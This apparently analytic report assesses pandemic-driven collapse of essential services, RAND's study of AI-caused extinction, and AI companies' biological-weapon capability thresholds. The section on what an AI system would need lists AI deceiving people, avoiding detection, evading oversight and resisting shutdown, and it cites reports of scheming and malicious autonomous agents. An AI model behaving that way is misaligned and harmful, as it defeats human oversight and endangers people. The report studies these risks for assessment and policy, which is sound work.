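| Respirators they would need | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| Respirators in national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| All respirators that could reach workers quickly | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |

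The range for the number of workers reflects different views of what society can do without. During COVID-19, government orders classed about 55 million Americans as essential. For the upper figure of about 45 million, Mulhall's team used an earlier assessment of individual jobs by Blueprint Biosecurity and Gryphon Scientific, which counted everyone in agriculture and healthcare and about two-fifths of industrial, service and military workers. The lower figure, 14 million, assumes that restaurants and shops close, drivers deliver food to homes, and only a fifth of healthcare staff work in person. It uses a framework that Gopal and colleagues proposed, so the two studies are not fully independent. (The simulated range goes slightly above 45 million because the team treated their lower and upper figures as the ends of a 90% interval, not as absolute limits.)

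The shortage looks fairly robust, since even the top of the supply range, 12 million, is below the bottom of the demand range. It disappears only if nearly every assumption is favorable. If 14 million workers were enough, 70% of them needed this kind of respirator and none needed a replacement, demand would be 9.8 million.

The supply estimate is also optimistic in one respect. About 4.8 million of the 7.1 million respirators are reusable ones that private employers already own, an estimate the team extrapolated from a survey. During an emergency, someone would have to find them, collect them from businesses that could close, and deliver them to the right workers. ALLFED concludes in a summary of the research that even a perfect effort to gather respirators from almost every source would fall short.

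One of the study's more hopeful but less discussed findings is that keeping respirator production going would take only about 270,000 respirators (110,000 to 660,000), including those for the delivery, telephone and energy workers the factories depend on. National stockpiles hold about 440,000 (210,000 to 670,000). The country could therefore probably protect the workers needed to make more respirators, even if it could not protect everyone at once. Mulhall and colleagues did not estimate how quickly production could then grow, which would largely determine how long the shortage lasted.

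To estimate whether a shortage of respirators would lead to a shortage of workers, an assessor would also need to know how many unprotected workers would fall ill or refuse to work, and how many absences each service could tolerate. The study estimates neither and gives no probability of collapse. Mulhall and colleagues call it an initial analysis, based partly on eight interviews, and say that distribution, logistics and healthcare need more attention. In April 2026 they released a revised version, in which they again found that demand far exceeded stockpiles.

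### What an assessor has to assume

Estimating the probability of collapse requires at least seven assumptions. The table shows the evidence that Mulhall's team and British planners provide for each, and the questions that evidence leaves unanswered.

| Assumption | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Absenteeism | Staff shortages during COVID-19, and a British planning figure of 20% at the peak | How many would stay away in a much deadlier pandemic |
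| Staffing level at which a service fails | Reports of disruption at water utilities and meat plants | The point at which a strained service stops |
| Links between sectors | Past power cuts, and studies of households that lost water or power | How fast failures spread, and how long backups last |
| Stocks | Estimates of respirator numbers | How long food, fuel and spare parts would last |
| Repair | Companies can postpone some maintenance | How long they can postpone it, and who could do urgent repairs |
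| Public behaviour | Experience of Ebola and COVID-19 | Whether people would stay at home when supplies ran short |
| Government response | Experience of COVID-19, plans and exercises | Whether governments could protect and supply the right people in time |

The most direct data are on absenteeism, but they come only from less severe conditions. The staffing threshold, meaning the share of essential workers needed to keep basic services running, matters just as much. Mulhall's team does not use its estimates of the vital workforce as thresholds. If they were read that way, the lower one would mean that three-quarters of essential workers could stay at home without basic services failing, and the upper one would mean that only 18% could. An absence rate of 20% would then be easily manageable under the lower estimate but too high under the upper one.

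The average also doesn't show which workers are missing. Suppose a control room needs four trained people on each shift, only four people have the training, and each is absent 20% of the time, independently of the others. All four will be present on only 41% of shifts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If six people have the training and any four will do, there will be enough on 90% of shifts. With 40% absence, there will be enough on 13% of shifts with four trained people and 54% with six. In this example, adding two trained people when absence is 40% helps more than halving the absence rate, which would raise the share of fully staffed shifts from 13% to only 41%.

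In a real pandemic, absences cluster because colleagues infect one another. Mulhall and colleagues cite industry guidance that one infection in a control room can put the entire shift into quarantine, so an energy company without a plan could run out of operators within weeks. They also report that employers in the food, water, energy and telecommunications industries all worry most about a few roles, such as operators, technicians and drivers. A model that treats all workers as interchangeable would leave out both this weakness and a cheap remedy, training more people for those roles in advance.

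The evidence for links between sectors is stronger for some steps than for others. A long power failure would undoubtedly interrupt water and communications. Mulhall and colleagues cite research suggesting that a ban on utility disconnections in the United States could have reduced COVID-19 infections by 9% and deaths by 15%, which supports the claim that people who lose services are more likely to catch and spread a disease. But those disconnections affected some households while the wider network kept running, so the finding is weak evidence of how many workers would stay away if the network itself failed.

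Two pandemics with the same peak absence could have very different results if one peak lasted three weeks and the other three months, because stocks and postponed maintenance can keep services running for only a limited time. A warehouse of food or a tank of generator fuel may keep people supplied until workers recover. Companies can also rank maintenance jobs by urgency and postpone some of them, but others can't wait long. Nuclear power stations, for example, need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, a job that brings hundreds of specialists close together. Backup generators help only while there is fuel, and Mulhall and colleagues warn that companies without priority contracts may be unable to get more.

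### What happened during Ebola and COVID-19

The best evidence for the role of fear comes from the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Rice yields fell by 12% across Liberia and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts. Mulhall and colleagues attribute this largely to fear of infection, because the disease was very deadly but relatively few people caught it. Gopal and colleagues are therefore right that fear can do serious damage when most people's risk is low.

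However, yields still reached 88% of their normal level nationally and at least 75% in the worst districts. That is a serious loss of food in a poor country, but far less than a general refusal to work would cause. It is also unclear whether a richer country would fare better or worse. Rice farming in Liberia needs many more workers than mechanised farming, so absences should reduce its output more. But a neighbour can probably help with a harvest more easily than a newcomer can run a power station.

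COVID-19 affected far more people and interrupted industrial services directly. American farms were short of 1.9% of their workers, and agricultural production fell by 2.6% in 2020. Meat processing dropped by 40% at the worst point, because people in those plants work close together and shout over the noise. A third of water utilities had staff shortages that affected their operations. But the rest of the food system did not collapse and the utilities kept supplying water, so g in the earlier formula evidently stayed below 1.

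This was partly because people adapted. Some workers in water treatment, electricity and the manufacture of materials for protective equipment lived at their workplaces for up to a month. In some cases, a second team quarantined at home before taking over. Other employers separated their shifts so that one infection could not spread to every crew. Mulhall and colleagues also cite a study in which sharing tasks among existing staff, instead of hiring people who might bring in the infection, could double the labour available at the peak of an epidemic.

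Some of these measures would not work in a much worse pandemic. Utilities can lend each other workers during a local shortage, but they have few to spare when all of them are short at once. Living at work suits a small team of specialists better than a large workforce. Migrant farm workers in crowded housing had more infections during COVID-19, and ALLFED notes that confining workers to a 200,000-employee iPhone factory in China led to protests. People's willingness to work during COVID-19 is also weak evidence that they would keep working during a pandemic that killed a large share of those infected.

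But people would also respond more strongly to a deadlier disease. People without vital jobs would have more reason to stay home, which would slow the spread. Governments could close whole industries and move their equipment and staff to essential services. Households can live for a time on much less than they normally use. A model that increases the danger but keeps everyone's behavior as it was in 2020 would overstate the chance of collapse, while one that assumes the same willingness to work would understate it.

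The past epidemics are therefore good evidence that moderate staff shortages do not automatically cascade into wider failures, but much weaker evidence about absence rates several times higher. Gopal's and Mulhall's teams make a good case that those higher rates could be dangerous, but neither establishes the absence rate at which the danger begins. This evidence does not support the categorical claim that societies "will" collapse.

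A failure of services would not have to be permanent. Mulhall and colleagues suggest preparing simpler substitutes, such as vehicles that run on gas made from wood, water delivered by truck, and shortwave radio. They acknowledge important gaps in these substitutes, especially for processing food and treating water. Such substitutes could keep many people alive during repairs, so an assessor should estimate how long services would be lost as well as the chance of losing them.

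### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government publishes a National Risk Register of the most serious emergencies the country might face. For each, officials plan around a reasonable worst case, which the government defines in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The guide puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic at between 5% and 25% over five years. The register assesses the chance of a biological attack separately.

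The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* entry, written for an earlier edition, describes the scenario as an emergency lasting at least nine months in which half the population falls ill, about 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 die. The scenario is pessimistic about the response, because it doesn't assume that changes in behaviour or government measures reduce transmission.

It is less pessimistic about services. The 840,000 deaths are 2.5% of the people who fall ill, with no separate allowance for people who die because food, water or power fails. The Cabinet Office's earlier 2016 National Risk Assessment, which the Covid-19 Inquiry has since released, assumed that absence from work could reach 20% for two to three weeks. It gave the pandemic an impact score of 2 for food and water and 2 for fuel, but 0 for electricity, gas and communications, so officials evidently expected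 strained supplies but no power cuts.

The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) kept the 20% figure from 2016 but warned that critical infrastructure "may also be affected" at the peak. It told planners to prepare for disruption to energy, food supplies and communications. Like the 2016 assessment, it said that a pandemic significantly worse than the reasonable worst case was possible.

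Gopal and colleagues do not contradict the register, because they are writing about the kind of extreme it leaves out. The register cannot rule out collapse, and its 5–25% is not an estimate of how likely collapse is. Leaving out extremes makes sense for a hospital or council deciding how much to prepare, but less sense for someone adding up expected harm, because much of that harm may come from the extremes.

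British officials already accept part of the argument about cascading failure. The 2026 guide warns that a national power failure could have a rapid "domino effect" on water, communications and transport, and says this edition of the register draws on the 2025 power cuts in Spain and Portugal. It also raises the impact score for a water supply failure to the highest level, after analysis showed much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected. But the register treats power and water failures as separate emergencies with their own causes. The 2016 and 2019 assessments listed an electricity network failure as a risk linked to a pandemic, without giving the probability that a pandemic would cause one, which an assessor of collapse would most need.

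Public behaviour is another weak point in the plans. In October 2016, more than 950 officials and emergency planners took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) concluded that the scenario and the participants' decisions rested on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how the public would react. It judged the UK's plans insufficient for a severe pandemic and recommended considering legal changes that would help keep essential services running. More widely, *Review of potential high leverage and inexpensive mitigations for reducing risk* notes that work on epidemics often assumes that supplies and personnel will be available, but they would not be in a collapse.

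Britain tested its plans again in 2025, in a national exercise called Pegasus with thousands of participants. According to the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, the full findings are due in winter 2026.

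## Could such an attack cause extinction?

Even a pandemic that cut off food and power would probably leave a great many people alive. Humanity would go extinct only if everyone died or if too few people survived to support themselves and have enough children. Researchers have no past cases to study and cannot run a trial, so they try to set outer limits on the risk. They state a hypothesis and try to disprove it, list the conditions that extinction would require, or take officials through an imagined crisis, but none of these methods produces a probability.

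The worst epidemics on record fell well short of causing human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population, and that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. So disease can destroy most of a population, although many indigenous peoples survived. Disease also contributed to 3.7% of the known extinctions of other species between 1500 and 2008. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Most of the debate is therefore about engineered agents, for which the record of natural epidemics may be a poor guide.

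### RAND's attempt to break a hypothesis

The most direct attempt to set a limit is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer also described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested this by looking for one in nuclear war, disease and climate change.

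They defined extinction as the death of the entire species, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

Finding one convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis, although failing to find one could not prove it. Because of the word "conclusively", a scenario that was merely possible would not disprove it. This is roughly what the team found for disease, where extinction seemed possible but was not conclusively shown.

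Nuclear war was easier to assess. The world has about 12,000 warheads, so the team could compare their effects with the number of people and the area of farmland. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with them. Disease has no comparable limit, because an agent that spreads from person to person multiplies as it goes, so the team had to consider who would survive. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

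This calculation is useful, but it assumes everyone is infected, so it leaves out people who would avoid infection. It also leaves out how the survivors would live. If one person in 10,000 survived everywhere, a city of a million would have about a hundred people left, with no working services and perhaps no way to find anyone else. Whether the species recovered would depend on how many people survived, where they were and what they could do.

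Vermeer's team concluded that extinction through disease would be extremely hard to bring about, partly because people live in so many places and would isolate themselves. But the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk and wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer's article calls pandemics "a plausible extinction threat", which sounds more worrying. The two statements are compatible if "plausible" means only that the team found no decisive reason why a pandemic couldn't cause extinction.

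The hypothesis came closest to breaking outside biology. The team thought that deliberately overheating the planet could be a true extinction threat, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in doing so. In all three cases, the authors thought extinction was plausible only if someone or something was deliberately trying to cause it. (The Sociable's headline is misleading, since Vermeer describes an analysis by three researchers and not a wargame.)

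### What an AI system would need

The study's most useful result is a list of four requirements. To cause human extinction, an AI system would need:

- the aim of causing it
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough to succeed
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

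Vermeer's team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. This allows an assessor to set an upper limit without estimating the whole probability. If C₁ to C₄ are the four conditions, then

P(extinction) ≤ the smallest of P(C₁), P(C₂), P(C₃) and P(C₄)

Here P(extinction) covers only extinction that an AI system brings about. Suppose, for illustration, that the four conditions have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 40% and 10%. The probability of extinction can't exceed 10%, the lowest of the four, however the conditions are related. Multiplying them would give only 0.4%, which is probably too low because the conditions, like the steps in an attack chain, are not independent. For example, a system that is good enough at planning to control physical systems may also be good at deceiving people. RAND's report lists the conditions to estimate but doesn't assign them probabilities,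 so it doesn't give a numerical limit.

The fourth requirement links extinction to the loss of vital workers. AI systems depend on people to supply electricity, run data centres and make spare parts. The authors expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI system trying to cause extinction with a disease could therefore disable itself before it finished. This is a strong obstacle today, but it would weaken if machines did more of the maintenance.

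The other requirements may also change. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The article also describes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Vermeer noted in 2025 that developers were trying to make AI more autonomous and had observed systems capable of scheming and deception. A list of necessary conditions needs regular review because it is reassuring only while at least one condition is clearly unmet.

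The list also describes an AI system acting for itself, while most assessments of biological risk concern people using AI as a tool. Human attackers would supply the aim and much of the physical work, so an AI system's failure to meet one of RAND's requirements would not necessarily stop them. They would still face a version of the fourth problem, because they would have to keep working while society failed around them. They would also have to die themselves. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members, which would not have been extinction by RAND's definition.

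### Objections to the study

In a reply called *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that Vermeer's team had given no reason why a future AI system would confine itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. It argued that the three researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves, so their failure to think of a workable route didn't show that none existed.

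This objection is right, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the study, but it is weaker against the findings about each route. Greater intelligence would not increase the number of existing warheads, for example. A reader commenting on the Observatory's article similarly argued that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools. But such physical limits are much easier to state for warheads than for biology, where new tools keep appearing.

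The Observatory's other main objection was that an AI system would not need to kill everyone at once. It could first take control, which requires far less violence, and then cause extinction later by any means and over any length of time. The article's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Netherlands' population of nine million, and led the country to surrender.

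The example shows that people may give up long before most of them are dead, but not that an AI system could take control in the same way or that extinction would follow. Still, the objection exposes a gap in the RAND team's method. The team tested whether each threat could kill everyone directly, but a threat that failed this test might still be one step in a longer sequence leading to extinction. A biological attack might therefore lead to extinction even if the disease itself could not kill everyone.

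The RAND report partly accepts this. In another passage that The Sociable quotes, it warns that a much smaller population would be less able to survive the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable group remained. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks disease is most plausible as one cause among several, but adds that extinction "remains a very high bar" even for several threats together.

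Some evidence suggests that small groups can last. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from causes unrelated to human activity, such as asteroids and volcanoes, is below 1 in 870,000. For most of that time people were few and had no industry. If the estimate applied to the survivors of a pandemic, their risk from such causes over 10,000 years would be at most about 1%. That may be too optimistic, because most people today, unlike early humans, do not know how to live without farms and power stations.

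The Observatory agreed with RAND's focus on what AI could do, as opposed to what it might want, and found the full report more nuanced than Vermeer's summary for the public. It pointed out that, according to the report, a variety of human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a novel pathogen one day. But it called the overall conclusion, that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, "vastly overconfident".

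Vermeer defends listing the requirements for extinction as better than the usual alternative, estimating its probability. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0% and 10%, but the team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy or reduce risk. A list of requirements at least identifies what to watch and prevent. This is a persuasive defence of the list, but it gives less support to Vermeer's further argument that society should not halt AI development over "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". That decision depends on how much people value AI's benefits and how much risk they will accept, neither of which the team studied.

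Later work has continued to look for things that researchers can observe. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which Moon co-wrote, derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Participants at a workshop summarised in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* recommended moving from broad scenarios to specific, measurable indicators, each with a threshold that would trigger action even when a full estimate of the risk was impractical. For extinction, that is probably more useful than refining a percentage, although it is difficult to choose an indicator that gives a warning early enough.

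### RAND's exercises with officials

RAND has also used exercises to explore how the United States should prepare for and respond to an AI-related biological crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with a total of 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, called Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a global pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

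*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report in the same series, on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, describes the usual format of these exercises. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation, and a facilitator leads them through a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In many sessions the participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Experts brief them, and they discuss what to do. The scenario then changes, usually for the worse, and they reconsider. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare notes from different sessions to find which judgements people's recommendations depended on.

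Participants in the Viral Uplift exercises had to judge whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats, which makes existing dangers somewhat worse, or a "game changer". They also had to judge whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, what would deter an adversary or escalate the conflict, and how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Their other proposals included monitoring the spread of biological weapons and doing more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

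The first of those judgements is largely about uplift, or how much AI helps an attacker, which laboratory trials and benchmarks have not settled. Officials who disagree about uplift are likely to want different policies, so the exercises give a reason to pay for better measurements. They also suggest that disease surveillance appeals to people who disagree about much else, perhaps because it is useful whatever caused an outbreak.

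An exercise cannot show how likely a crisis is, because the designers decide that it will happen. All ten groups faced a pandemic because the scenario included one. The researchers also could not treat the proportion of groups that contained the pandemic as the probability of containing a real one, because the outcome would depend on what the facilitator allowed to happen, and the participants were not a random sample of the people who would be in charge. Smith and colleagues chose participants for their careers, experience and knowledge. They also made small changes to the scenario between sessions to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible in an exercise but would be a serious flaw in an experiment.

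Girven, who co-wrote the Viral Uplift report, says that the aim of the series of exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". The sessions produce data about how people reason under pressure, and can reveal that officials lack a plan or need a particular piece of information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) ran a similar exercise on AI and the life sciences at the Munich Security Conference for senior leaders from government, industry and civil society. The Viral Uplift scenario concerned a pandemic and an arms race, and it provides no evidence about whether either could end in extinction.

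### Long-run estimates

Some researchers have nevertheless estimated the probability of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review collects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the coming century from *The Precipice* (2020), Snyder-Beattie and Millett's 2017 estimates for biological weapons, and the results of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophes.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Period | Estimate |
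|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Engineered pandemics | Coming century | 1 in 30 |
| Snyder-Beattie and Millett | Extinction mainly from a biological weapon or engineered agent | No period given | "Extremely low", but possible |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Coming century | About 1 in 6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | Extinction from any cause | Before 2100 | 19% |

Only the first two rows concern biology, and they differ widely. One puts the risk at 1 in 30, while the other describes it as "extremely low". Part of the gap may come from definitions. Ord's total is for existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. A pandemic that left scattered survivors who could never rebuild would count toward Ord's total but not toward an estimate of extinction alone.

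Definitions probably don't explain all of it. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's figure for engineered pandemics as too high.

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.034% a year. The experts Williams and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. If that rate held, about one in nine such epidemics would have to become an existential catastrophe for Ord to be right. That seems very high, given how far past pandemics were from causing one. Ord's estimate makes more sense if new technology makes engineered pandemics much more frequent or much more severe later in the century.

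The two estimates for all causes are close, at about 17% and 19%, but this gives little reassurance because both are subjective judgements from the same small field. Most of the risk in each comes from technologies that were new or did not yet exist. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes such estimates as partly guesswork. Ord says they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", though even that is disputed for engineered pandemics.

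None of these figures isolates AI's contribution to biological risk. Ord estimates the risks from engineered pandemics and unaligned AI separately, at 1 in 30 and 1 in 10. A pandemic that someone caused with AI's help could plausibly belong to the first category, while one that an AI system caused for its own ends could belong to either. An assessor can safely add the two estimates only after deciding where such cases belong. Surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem. In one survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Their answers covered every way AI might do so, so they can't serve as estimates for disease.

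Small differences between these probabilities can outweigh everything else in a calculation of expected harm. Suppose the chance of an attack killing eight billion people were 1 in 100,000 each year. The expected toll would be 80,000 deaths a year, 40 times Righetti's baseline estimate for epidemics caused by lone attackers. At 1 in 10 million, it would be 800. Assessors can't tell those two probabilities apart with existing evidence. People who also count the lives of future generations would give extinction still more weight, while critics worry that such high stakes could distract from present harms or justify authoritarian measures. Assessors would do better to report extinction risk separately, because in a single total the least certain number determines the result.

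## How do companies and governments act on this evidence?

Companies have to decide whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards, long before the evidence is conclusive. The leading companies have therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they say they will add safeguards or restrict a model. Governments have mostly let companies choose their own thresholds, though some now require companies to have and follow a safety framework.

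### The companies' thresholds

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues set out the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind side by side. All the thresholds cover chemical as well as biological weapons. The last column of this table takes a distinction that Anterola and colleagues draw for cyberattacks and applies it to biology.

| Threshold | Who would get the help | Baseline in the wording | Harm | Defined by |
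|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | None | Weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Capability, with a scale of harm |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (April 2026 wording) | Attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | None | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Capability, with a scale of harm |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | Tools available in 2021 | A known threat, with no minimum scale | Capability |
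| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the whole job itself | None | A highly dangerous new threat | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | None | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Outcome |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would result. That harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and what else might stop them. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies assessed it correctly.

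An outcome threshold is closer to what governments want to know, but applying it requires estimating how many attackers there are and what they intend, and those estimates are among the weakest inputs in Righetti's model. A capability threshold is easier to test but doesn't show how much harm would follow. The three companies' wording doesn't include a number for how much help is too much.

The lower thresholds are fairly similar, because each concerns someone without expert training or great resources. The upper ones are harder to compare, because Google DeepMind has none for biology, and Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI had not yet turned its Critical threshold into something its published tests could measure.

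Anthropic has found the wording of its own thresholds hard to apply. Its April 2026 policy doesn't specify which test results would mean that a model had crossed a threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company said that it was hard to be confident about CB-1. It also said that "many models already" gave the significant help described in CB-2 if the wording was read literally, but that this reading did not match the risk it was worried about. It expected to revise the wording.

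Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, called CB-2. By September, Anthropic was describing CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which it considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. The new wording is better in one way, since a good textbook can significantly help an expert without making an attack much more likely. But it also sounds harder to reach than the old wording, and Anthropic adopted it while becoming less certain in its judgements about CB-2. An announcement in April that a model has not reached CB-2 may therefore not refer to the same level of ability as one in September.

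### Failing to rule out danger

When companies have added safeguards, they have usually done so because they could not rule out that a model was dangerous, which requires much less evidence than proving that it was.

Suppose a company decides that doubling novices' chance of success would be dangerous, and runs a trial. If the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 2.3 to 4 times, the company has good evidence of danger. If it runs from 0.8 to 1.5 times, the company has ruled out a doubling, at least for that task and those participants. An interval from 0.8 to 3 times is inconclusive. Small trials usually produce wide intervals like this, so the company's decision depends on how it treats inconclusive results.

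A company can add safeguards to a model whenever it can't rule out danger, or only after it finds proof of danger. Under the first rule, weak evidence burdens the company and its legitimate users, which gives the company a reason to fund a better trial. The second rule leaves the public exposed when evidence is weak, and the company may benefit from not looking very hard. The first rule is clearly better when the possible harm is an epidemic, but outsiders can easily mistake a precaution for a finding. A company that says it is treating a model as dangerous may know very little about how much the model would actually help an attacker.

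Anthropic first made such a decision for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after failing to rule out CB-1. OpenAI first did so in July, for ChatGPT agent. It did so again in August for GPT-5, saying that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached High. These are some of the main decisions from May 2025 onwards, taken from Anterola and colleagues up to April 2026 and from Anthropic's system cards or accounts of them after that:

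| Date | Model | What the company decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | To treat it as past CB-1, provisionally and as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | To treat it as High, as a precaution |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | That it had not reached Google DeepMind's threshold |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | To keep treating it as past CB-1, while finding CB-2 less clear to rule out |
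| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | To keep treating it as High, with tests meant to rule out Critical |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | To keep the CB-1 decision, and that it had not reached CB-2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | To treat it as past CB-1 but not CB-2, with less confidence than before |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | To treat it as past CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | That it was past CB-1 but short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
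| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | That it had not reached CB-2 |

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so their rows do not show their latest decisions.

Anthropic's language about the lower level, CB-1, has become firmer. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. In July, Anthropic still wrote that it would "treat" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In September, it wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have those capabilities. Read literally, the September wording states a finding rather than a precaution, though the change might be only a matter of phrasing.

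When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, it assumed that the model had, but when it was unsure about the higher threshold, CB-2, it concluded that the model had not. The situations differed in that Anthropic had some positive evidence that its models fell short of CB-2, such as participants' failure to produce workable plans. Even so, serious doubt no longer always leads the company to apply the stricter classification, as it did with Opus 4.

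This is consistent with a change in the company's policy. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes the February 2026 version as putting less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can use more evidence, but it makes the company's decision harder for outsiders to dispute.

### The evidence on CB-2

Anthropic uses tests with people and automated tests to judge whether a model has reached CB-2. In one automated test, where the model predicts and designs biological sequences, Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic considers a good score on this test an early sign that is necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. That seems right, because designing a sequence on a computer is only one part of producing something that works.

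To test Mythos 5.2, the company had teams of specialists use it on difficult research problems that stood in for weapons work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In another about rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5.

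But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered. It sometimes cited research only superficially related to the problem.

The time savings look impressive but are weak evidence about CB-2. An expert who reaches an unworkable plan in two days instead of three weeks is not much closer to a weapon, though they could use the time saved to try again. The estimates of time saved also came from participants and graders, not from a comparison with teams who worked without the model. The feasibility scores are more relevant, and they support Anthropic's conclusion.

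Mowshowitz agreed with that conclusion but wanted to know what result would have changed it. Each new model does moderately better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the improvement is enough. Mowshowitz doubted that this method would reveal a sudden change in advance. This is a fair criticism. If Anthropic had said beforehand that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing CB-2, readers could see how far the model was from that threshold. Such a cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, but Anthropic would have chosen it before seeing the results.

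*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the CB-2 assessment depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with people. It reports no known new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. With new Mythos models in June, September and November, a company that relies on slow tests will have trouble keeping up.

### Safeguards as a reduction in exposure

A company can conclude that a model is past a danger threshold and still release it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields have to apply for access.

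Anterola and colleagues represent this with a single number:

expected harm under a release condition = s × expected harm with public access

Here, harm means the additional harm that AI enables, and s measures exposure on a scale with no upper limit. Public access through the company's own servers has an s of 1. Checks on customers and restrictions on use lower s below 1. Releasing the model for anyone to download can raise s above 1, because the company can no longer control how people use or modify it.

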